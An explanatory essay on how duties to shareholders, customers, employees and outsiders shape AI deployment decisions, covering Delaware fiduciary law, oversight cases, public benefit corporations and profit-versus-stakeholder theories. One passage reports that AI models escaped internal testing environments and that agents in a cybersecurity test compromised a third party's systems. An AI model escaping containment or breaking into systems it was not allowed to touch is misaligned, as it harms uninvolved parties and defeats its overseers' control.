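# Conflicting obligations to shareholders, customers and employees, and how they shape corporate decisions about AI deployment

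## Who a company answers to, and what a decision to deploy AI involves

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence must decide which systems to put into use, when, and with what precautions. Shareholders fund these systems, customers pay for them, employees build them or work alongside them, and people with no tie to the company may gain or suffer from them. Anyone with such an interest is a stakeholder. Stakeholders' interests largely overlap, since almost everyone benefits from a product that works and harms nobody. They conflict when, for example, another month of safety testing would reduce sales, or a company could serve its customers more cheaply with fewer staff.

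Developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are companies that train AI models and offer them to others. Adopters are companies that use AI in their own products or work, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its help page. Many large technology companies are both. Deployment means putting a system into use, whether by a company's own staff or through release to the public.

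### What a company owes shareholders, customers and employees

Shareholders supply capital in return for a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. If a company with revenue of $100 million pays $85 million to employees, suppliers, lenders and the tax office, the other $15 million belongs to the shareholders. If revenue drops by $10 million and the bills stay the same, the shareholders' part shrinks to $5 million, while employees still receive their full wages. Shareholders are the first to gain or lose, which is the usual argument for letting them elect the directors. But they can lose no more than they invested, so if a product does more damage than the company is worth, other people bear the rest.

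Customers give a company money, or data and attention if the service is free, and can expect the product it promised. If the product falls short, they can claim a refund or damages, but they have no claim to a share of the profits. Their main power is to leave. A developer's customers are often adopters with customers of their own, who may have no agreement with the developer.

Employees give their labour and knowledge in exchange for wages and safe working conditions. In most countries they have no vote on what the company releases, although German law reserves seats on the supervisory boards of large companies for employees' representatives. They can quit, which hurts an employer most when their skills are scarce. Many people at AI companies also own shares, so they too lose money when a delay costs shareholders money.

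Members of each of these groups disagree among themselves. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of Claude, and the US Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six of the company's investors. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another thought the company had done the right thing even if it lost money by it. Six out of roughly 270 investors is a tiny sample, but their disagreement shows that directors may be guessing at what shareholders want.

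### Contract, statute and fiduciary duty

A company's obligations come from different sources of law, and the source determines who can enforce them. A contract binds the parties who agreed to it to its written terms. If a developer promises a hospital group that its service will run 99.9% of the time and it falls short, the hospital group has a claim under the contract, but a patient whose appointment was lost usually does not.

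Statutes such as minimum wage, workplace safety and consumer protection laws apply whether or not anyone agreed to them, and a regulator can often enforce them even when no individual complains. Statutes can also give legal weight to promises that companies first made voluntarily. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Courts add some duties of their own, such as taking reasonable care not to injure strangers.

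Fiduciary duty requires someone who manages another's affairs to act loyally and carefully. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. It does not list required acts, because it has to cover decisions that nobody could specify in advance, such as whether to hold back a new model for six weeks. Contracts and statutes set what the company must and must not do, and fiduciary duty governs how directors choose among the remaining options. Shareholders can sue over a breach, often on the company's behalf, but customers and employees generally cannot.

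### People outside the company

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not take part in it. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a developer an extra $50 million, but criminals using the model would do an expected $80 million of damage to businesses that never bought it. If the developer pays for none of the damage, it gains $50 million from early release, even though the net result for everyone is a $30 million loss. This can happen without anyone at the company being callous, because the $80 million never appears in its accounts. If a court made the developer pay a share of the damage, early release would still be profitable as long as that share was below 62.5% (50/80).

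Releasing a model can also benefit outsiders. A model that helps programmers find security flaws protects people who will never pay for it, and delaying its release leaves them exposed for longer. Externalities therefore do not by themselves imply that companies release too early.

A company can harm outsiders without releasing anything. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over one summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. In one episode, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of a third party that had not bought or agreed to anything. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) covers the changes OpenAI made afterwards.

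Outsiders like this have no say in the decision because they have no shares to vote, no contract to enforce and no job to quit. Often nobody can identify them until the harm has happened, and even if somebody could, thousands of strangers would have to find one another and bargain with the company together. Their interests influence the decision instead through statutes and lawsuits, public pressure, or commitments the company makes voluntarily.

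### The choices in a deployment decision

Few deployment decisions are a simple choice between releasing a model and not releasing it. A developer can release a model widely, delay it, limit who gets access, add safeguards, keep it for internal use, withdraw it later, or combine several of these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions for each. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and monitors them closely. Once outsiders have access, it must also guard against large-scale misuse.

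OpenAI used most of these options with GPT-6 Astra within a few weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

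Safeguards burden both customers and shareholders. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Shareholders are affected because monitoring everything the model does with outside tools has a "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether to use a model internally is a separate decision from whether to release it, because a model can speed up a developer's research long before customers see it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays. Johnson reported that Anthropic postponed a public release by six weeks because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. It also restricted employees' use of a frontier model while it did more testing and tightened monitoring.

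A developer can easily withdraw a service that runs on its own computers. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot get them back from people who have downloaded them.

### Who decides at a developer

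A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and very large commitments, and oversees risk. It meets a few times a year and depends heavily on what managers report. Managers handle the rest, which normally includes prices, features and release dates. A board can reserve some decisions for itself or assign oversight of them to a committee of directors, but most deployment decisions never reach a board vote.

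Several developers have written down their procedure for deciding whether to release the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route. The release decision then follows these steps.

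1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
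4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or narrower conditions of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

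The Safety Advisory Group can advise on decisions but cannot block them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, may reappoint members after their one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. Only the directors can overrule the chief executive in this procedure. Employees outside the group can ask for a summary of the test results and raise concerns about violations. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026. That September, the company still applied the Critical threshold from the 2025 version to Astra.

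Other developers disclose less. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Companies also keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now give approval when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists.

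Procedures like these cover a small part of what developers decide. A feature that might make some users unhappy, or a tool that might put some of them out of work, falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Managers decide on such products through the ordinary process, and the weight they give each group's interests depends on who takes part in the decision.

### Who decides at an adopter

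An adopter's decision looks more like any other large purchase. If an insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions about claims, for example, the head of the claims department might propose it. Purchasing staff would negotiate the price, lawyers and security specialists would check the terms and the handling of personal data, and a senior executive would approve the spending. The board may hear of it only if the sum is large or the plan changes the company's strategy.

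The insurer has much the same options as a developer, on a smaller scale. It can try the system in one office, have an employee check each answer before it goes out, let only staff use it, or drop it. The insurer cannot see how the developer trained the model and has to rely on the developer's tests, but it knows its own customers, and it alone decides what happens to the claims staff. What it can do with the system also depends on the developer's terms of use. The Pentagon, also an adopter, quarrelled with Anthropic over restrictions of this kind.

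### A case where the groups wanted different things

In October 2025 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow adults to have sexually explicit conversations, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The company planned the feature for December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely that March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes who wanted what.

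Some adult customers wanted the "Adult Mode" that Altman had promised. Some employees doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a risk to the company's reputation, and investors reportedly preferred a business product that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools. Children might also gain access, because OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking identity documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults and that there were 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

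Employees and investors had different reasons, but both groups' reasons favoured dropping the feature, so the outcome cannot show which group had more influence. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but that rests on two unnamed people, and OpenAI had other reasons to retreat. Its advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, its engineers struggled to keep illegal material out of the model's answers, and at least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Customers had the least enforceable claim. Altman had promised the feature in a post on X, and adults who had been looking forward to it could do little except cancel their subscriptions.

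## What the law requires and allows directors to do

OpenAI shelved Adult Mode even though it might have brought in new revenue. The common view that company law requires directors to maximise profit, and so denies them the freedom to make such a choice, is about half right. American courts have held that a for-profit company exists to benefit its shareholders, and directors who openly reject that aim can lose in court. But the same courts leave it almost entirely to directors to decide what will benefit shareholders, over what period and at what risk.

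Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware. The state where a company incorporates sets the rules for its directors, wherever its offices are. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware, and so have OpenAI and Anthropic. Judges of Delaware's Court of Chancery decide company disputes without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

### Three cases behind the duty to maximise profit

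Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders, within the law. Its most famous case is Dodge v. Ford. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped paying special dividends so that the company could cut the price of its cars and build a large new plant. He said that the company had made too much money and should share the gains with workers and the public. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% and had started a rival car company, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million, and wrote that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But the judges said they were not business experts and refused to block the new plant. They also left the price cut alone, so Ford still did most of what he had wanted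 to do.

In Revlon (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a board has decided to sell a company, it must get shareholders the best price. A firm controlled by the financier Ronald Perelman was trying to buy Revlon, the cosmetics maker, but the board preferred another bidder, partly because that bidder promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. The board gave the preferred bidder a cheap option on two divisions, which ended the bidding. The court struck the deal down, ruling that the board could not accept a lower price to protect the noteholders. This is the closest American law comes to a true duty to maximise shareholder value, but it applies only when control of a company is up for sale or the company is breaking up, so a decision about when to release an AI product does not trigger it.

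The third case is the one most often quoted against companies with a mission. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) ruled on a dispute over craigslist, then the most popular classified advertising site in the United States. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake in one block. They also issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

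Chandler cancelled both measures. Newmark and Buckmaster had admitted that they were not trying to maximise the company's economic value, and Chandler held that they could not defend that policy against a shareholder who wanted a return: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), many commentators took the ruling as decisive proof that shareholder wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company.

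Chandler's ruling against craigslist's poison pill left directors room to consider groups other than shareholders. He judged the pill under a stricter test that Delaware courts keep for takeover defences, in which directors must show that they acted reasonably, and he found that the real motive was to punish eBay. He did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he upheld a change to the board's election rules that ended eBay's guaranteed seat. In ordinary cases, he wrote, the court will not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture end up helping shareholders. Quoting Revlon, he said a board may consider other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders".

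Ford and the owners of craigslist made no serious attempt to justify their decisions as good for shareholders. An article in the law review *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1* points out that both openly told the court that shareholder wealth was not their goal. The reasons directors give therefore matter greatly. A board that delays a model because it cares more about humanity than about its investors risks a lawsuit, but it is legally safe if it orders the same delay because an accident would drive away customers and bring in regulators.

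### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule protects directors, and judges apply it to most board decisions. Chandler set out the steps a court follows in applying it.

1. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was in the company's best interests.
2. The shareholder who is suing has to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith.
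3. If the shareholder fails, the decision stands as long as the court can attribute it to "any rational business purpose".
4. If the shareholder succeeds, the burden moves to the directors, who must prove that the decision was entirely fair.

Shlensky v. Wrigley, an Illinois case from 1968, illustrates how easily directors can show a rational purpose. The Chicago Cubs were then the only major-league baseball team without floodlights. Their president, Philip Wrigley, allegedly refused to install them because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued over the lost ticket sales. The judges dismissed the case and supplied their own business reasons for his refusal, noting that a worse neighbourhood might keep fans away or lower the value of the ballpark.

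Suppose a developer's board can earn $50 million by releasing a model on time, or wait six weeks and fix its safeguards. The directors conclude from the test results that the fix would remove a 5% chance of an incident costing the company $2 billion, an expected saving of $100 million. A shareholder challenge to that delay would probably fail. The directors need to have looked into the matter and to have had a business reason for waiting, such as protecting the company's reputation, avoiding future lawsuits or keeping the trust of large customers. They do not have to prove that 5% was the right number, or that they had a number at all.

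The rule would have protected the directors equally if they had read the same results, judged the risk to be 1% and released on time. The calculation also counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also harms the company. If it doesn't, the directors need some other link to shareholders' interests to justify waiting. Courts accept very loose links, so this requirement seldom stops a board that wants to be careful, but it does not encourage other boards to be careful.

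Directors may not knowingly break the law to make money, even when the fine is smaller than the gain. The standard example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose shareholders alleged that its chief executive had knowingly violated mine safety laws to cut costs. So if an early release would earn a developer $50 million but breach the safety framework that California's SB-53 requires it to follow, the directors may not knowingly approve the release on the grounds that the fine would be smaller.

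### The duty to oversee risk

The business judgment rule deals with decisions, while a separate line of cases deals with a board's failure to pay attention, which often leads to disaster. It began in 1996 with Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Its directors paid nothing in the settlement of a related shareholder lawsuit, but the judge who approved it wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches it. Shareholders have since brought "Caremark claims" on the grounds that a board either had no reporting system or had one and consciously ignored what it learned.

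For more than twenty years, almost all claims that directors had neglected to oversee their company failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived one that a lower court had dismissed, brought by a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports that three people died and that the company recalled every product, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. Food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. Managers' compliance with the food regulator's rules did not excuse the directors, who had not tried to monitor food safety themselves.

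Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the planes' noses down. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let shareholders pursue the directors on both grounds. The shareholders alleged that none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from its development until regulators grounded it.

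The parties settled the case before trial in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. By 2020 the crashes had cost the company about $22.5 billion, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, so the settlement recovered roughly 1% of the loss. The other terms probably mattered more. Boeing had to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, set up a safety organisation that reports to the committee, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and split the jobs of chief executive and chair.

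### Why most oversight claims fail

Blue Bell and Boeing remain exceptions. A claim for damage to a company belongs to the company, so shareholders who want to bring it must first show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. Usually they must show, with specific facts and before any witness has testified, that a majority of the directors are themselves likely to be liable. Zurn called this "extremely difficult to do" in the Boeing opinion, although the shareholders in that case succeeded in doing it. The shareholders must show bad faith, which means that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and even gross carelessness is not enough.

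Boeing's next accident tested whether improving oversight would protect its directors from liability. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued again, with 95 pages of allegations based on warnings the board had received. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and safety had come up at every board meeting. Managers had told directors that employees kept certifying work incorrectly and that the remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not count that as a red flag, because managers were still working on the problem.

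The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as ordinary business decisions. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety. The two Boeing rulings give directors a strong reason to ask about safety but a much weaker one to act on what they learn, because a board that receives no safety reports can be liable, while one that reads them and backs a plausible plan is very hard to sue, even if the plan fails.

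### What "mission critical" could mean for an AI company

There is a good argument that model safety is mission critical for an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each depend on a small family of models, much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and one grave incident could threaten the whole company. A conglomerate that also sells advertising or office software could argue that it depends less on any one model, but that argument may not succeed. Boeing was also diversified, with four divisions, and commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017.

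If a court agreed, a developer's board would need its own regular source of information about dangerous capabilities, security and misuse, rather than relying on managers to mention problems. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the sort of body that Marchand encourages. Its directors would be most exposed to liability if staff told them of a serious and continuing breach and they did nothing.

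In the 2026 ruling, Zurn relied heavily on a distinction between legal risk and business risk. Directors have no discretion to break the law, so a court can tell when they have ignored a violation. But they must use business judgment to decide how much danger to accept in a lawful activity, and no Delaware case has yet held directors liable purely for failing to monitor business risk. Zurn cited, among other precedents, a case about SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. The judge in that case reasoned that, unless a law requires otherwise, companies can decide as a business matter how hard to work at preventing crimes by third parties.

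Oversight suits may do little to discipline AI companies, because few binding rules tell a developer how safe a model must be. If staff warn a board that a model could help criminals attack hospitals, and the board releases it anyway, the directors can say that they weighed a business risk, provided no statute forbids the release. Laws such as SB-53 change this slightly, because a report that the company is ignoring its own safety framework would look much more like a red flag that Delaware judges recognise. Directors have less reason to worry about such a report if the framework is vague.

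### Section 172 and the constituency statutes

Other legislatures have included stakeholders in the definition of directors' duties. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he or she believes in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole" (members are shareholders). In doing so, the director must "have regard" to other matters, including long-term consequences, employees' interests, relations with customers and suppliers, the community and the environment, and the company's reputation.

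Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 puts shareholders first, but it also requires directors to consider other interests, including those of employees and customers, which Delaware law does not. Employees and customers cannot sue under section 172, however, and shareholders need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf. ClientEarth, an environmental group that held 27 shares in Shell, sought permission in 2023 to sue the oil company's directors over its climate strategy. The High Court refused, largely because balancing such considerations is the directors' job.

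American constituency statutes are looser. Pennsylvania passed one in 1983, and more than thirty other states followed, though not Delaware. Many did so to help local companies fight off takeovers. A typical statute says that directors may consider the effects of a decision on employees, customers, suppliers and communities. Some add that directors need not give any group's interests priority, so a board in those states could turn down a high bid to save jobs, which Revlon would not allow. The statutes rarely require a board to consider these groups, and they give employees and customers no right to sue.

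The wording of directors' duties may make little difference in court when the decision is whether to adopt AI. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Ahern, 2026) examines several common-law countries and finds such decisions "pretty watertight from challenge". Irish judges ask whether the director honestly believed that the decision served the company, while Australian judges apply a more objective test, but shareholders would struggle to win in either country. If an insurer's directors replaced half of the claims department with a chatbot, or refused to buy one, a shareholder who sued over the decision would almost certainly lose.

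Ahern allows for narrow exceptions. Directors might breach their duties if they never considered the company's interests at all, or if one of them hid something important from the rest, such as an audit that had found faults in an AI system before the board voted to extend its use. Using AI unlawfully would also be hard to defend, as would "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI to impress investors. None of these exceptions depends on whether adopting the system was wise or fair to the staff.

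### The public benefit corporation

Delaware lets companies change the duty by organizing as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its charter. A PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The statute does not rank these or specify how to weigh them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, though each has added arrangements of its own.

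Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could therefore have used craigslist's defence without having to argue that shareholders would gain in the end. They can say openly that they are giving up some profit to protect strangers. Although they must also consider those strangers' interests, the statute makes it unlikely that they would be held liable for ignoring them. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This test is close to the business judgment rule, but directors may act for a wider set of reasons.

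Only shareholders can enforce the balance. The directors owe no duty to the public or to the people affected, so if criminals use a PBC's model to attack a business, that business has no claim under this statute. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, going public cuts the stake needed from $10 billion to $2 million. The lower threshold has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). A few employees with valuable shares could now pool them and sue if they thought the board was neglecting the mission, and investors could sue just as easily if they thought it was neglecting their returns.

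The difference between a public benefit corporation (PBC) and an ordinary corporation would be clearest in a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of the company's value that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to control a public forum. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price.

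Gadinis is right about Twitter, but an ordinary Delaware board has more room to refuse a bid than that example suggests. In 2011 Chandler let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, block a bidder offering a large premium because they sincerely believed the shares were worth still more. Twitter's directors could hardly have made that claim, because their own advisers' figures contradicted it. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), they would have had another lawful reason to refuse. They could also have accepted, because the statute requires directors to balance interests but doesn't require a particular result. If they had refused, shareholders angry at losing the premium could have voted them out.

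Nobody knows how a court would treat a public benefit corporation (PBC) that gave up billions of dollars for its mission. The publicly traded PBCs that Ortutay mentions, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic and sell products that seldom endanger the public.

Whatever a company's legal form, the law permits restraint far more often than it requires it. The law does not specify how much profit a developer should give up to make a model safer, or how to weigh a small chance of disaster against the certain benefits of releasing sooner. If two boards read the same test results and one released the model while the other waited, both would very probably win if sued. But shareholders can still vote directors out, and a board that expects them to do so may be far less cautious than the law allows.

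## What companies should maximise, and what the evidence shows

The law lets directors either launch a model or hold it back, so their choice depends largely on what they think a company is for and what they personally stand to gain. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about what a company should maximise. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to a single decision.

### A launch decision in numbers

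Suppose a developer can launch a model now and earn $100 million, with a 10% chance of an accident that does $300 million of harm. It could instead spend three months improving the safeguards, which would cut its earnings to $80 million and the chance of an accident to 1%. The expected harm is $30 million if it launches now and $3 million if it waits. Counting only profit and harm, launching now is worth $70 million (100 − 30) and waiting is worth $77 million (80 − 3), so waiting is better overall by $7 million.

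The company usually pays for only part of the harm. Let L be the share it expects to pay, through damages, fines or lost customers. In millions of dollars, it then expects to make 100 − 30L if it deploys now and 80 − 3L if it waits. Waiting costs it $20 million in earnings and saves it $27L million, so a company that cares only about profit will wait if L is greater than 20/27, or about 0.74.

| Share of harm the company pays (L) | Launch now ($ million) | Wait three months ($ million) | More profitable choice |
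|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | Launch |
| 0.2 | 94 | 79.4 | Launch |
| 0.5 | 85 | 78.5 | Launch |
| 0.74 | 77.8 | 77.8 | About equal |
| 1 | 70 | 77 | Wait |

At L = 0.2, launching earns the company $14.6 million more than not launching, but leaves everyone together $7 million worse off. A law could remove this conflict by raising L. Otherwise, someone inside the company has to care about harm the company does not pay for.

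The example leaves out what customers gain from having the model sooner. If those three months were worth more than $7 million to them, beyond the price they pay, launching now would be the better choice overall.

### Friedman's case for profit

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for profit in a newspaper essay, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He reasoned that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the company as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who goes further, for example by cutting pollution more than the law requires or the company's interests justify, is spending other people's money. The money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise and from employees if wages fall. Friedman compared this to taxing people and deciding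 how to spend the proceeds, which he considered a job for elected governments. He also doubted that running a company taught anyone how to solve social problems.

At L = 0.2, an executive who followed Friedman would launch the model. Waiting would cost shareholders $14.6 million to protect strangers, and nobody elected the executive to make that choice. Voters who want fewer accidents can support a law that makes developers pay for more of the harm. Friedman knew that politics is slow, but he thought people who had failed to persuade a majority should not use companies to get their way.

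Friedman's position left executives more freedom than its reputation suggests. He had no objection to a company paying for amenities in a town where it was a major employer, if this helped it recruit. He did think it was hypocritical to call this social responsibility. He also accepted that sole owners could give up as much of their own profit as they liked. *Who is Milton Friedman*, a textbook chapter from Boise State University, suggests that people may exaggerate his differences with those who want companies to serve other stakeholders.

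Friedman's argument is weakest on harm to outsiders. He defended markets on the grounds that cooperation in them is voluntary and so benefits everyone who takes part, but outsiders harmed by a model have not agreed to anything. Friedman accepted that some matters need government, so his argument depends on governments having already banned such harm or made companies pay for it. Where governments have done neither, an executive who launches at L = 0.2 also moves money from the victims to the shareholders without a vote.

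### Stakeholder theory and the problem of several goals

In a 1984 book, the management scholar R. Edward Freeman argued that managers must consider the interests of "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" their organisation's aims. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) distinguish two uses of this idea. Some people mean that a company should treat stakeholders well because doing so makes money in the long run, which Friedman would have accepted. Others mean that stakeholders' welfare matters for its own sake, so directors should sometimes help them at shareholders' expense. Only the second view, usually called stakeholder governance, could change the decision at L = 0.2.

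One economic argument for stakeholder governance rests on the fact that contracts cannot cover everything. An employee may spend years learning skills that are useful at only one company, and a customer may build its own software around one developer's model. Both are vulnerable if the company changes its terms, and they will commit less if they expect it to take advantage of them. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) cites research suggesting that managers may need to depart from maximising value in the short run to encourage such commitments. The argument does not extend to people who have no dealings with the company.

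The best-known objection came from Michael Jensen, a Harvard economist, who argued in 2001 that a manager who has to maximise several things at once has no usable goal. If launching a product now would earn more profit but waiting would prevent more harm, telling a manager to care about both does not settle when to launch. The manager also needs to know how much profit to give up for each unit of harm avoided. Jensen argued that without this rate, managers can justify whatever they already wanted to do, and nobody can tell whether they have done well. He recommended that companies maximise their long-run market value, treat stakeholders well as a means to that end, and leave externalities to governments.

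Jensen was right that managers need a rate of exchange between goals, but that doesn't mean the rate for harm to outsiders should be zero. If the developer's directors count each dollar of expected harm as a dollar, they again have a single goal to maximise, and waiting beats launching by 77 to 70.

The harder problem is that nobody knows whether the chance of an accident is really 10%. If it were 3%, launching would be worth 91, clearly more than waiting, so directors who wanted to launch could favour the lower estimate. Profit forecasts are uncertain too, but directors can eventually check them against actual profits, whereas an accident that does not happen leaves no record of how likely it was. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a similar difficulty at OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that because the goal of benefiting society is open-ended,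 a company cannot use incentives to make the people responsible for its mission pursue that goal.

### Shareholders who care about more than money

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's premise that executives work for the owners, but they deny that owners want only money. Many shareholders pay extra for electric cars or fair-trade coffee. If they would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution, they may want their companies to do the same. Hart and Zingales therefore think companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, rather than market value.

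Friedman would have said that a company should make as much money as it can and let shareholders give it to causes they choose. Hart and Zingales agree about charitable donations, which shareholders can make equally well themselves. They disagree with him when harm is cheaper to prevent than to repair. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend the profits on campaigning for gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. In the launch example, waiting costs $20 million and prevents $27 million of expected harm. If the company launched and paid shareholders the extra $20 million, they could give it all to victims and still not cover the expected harm.

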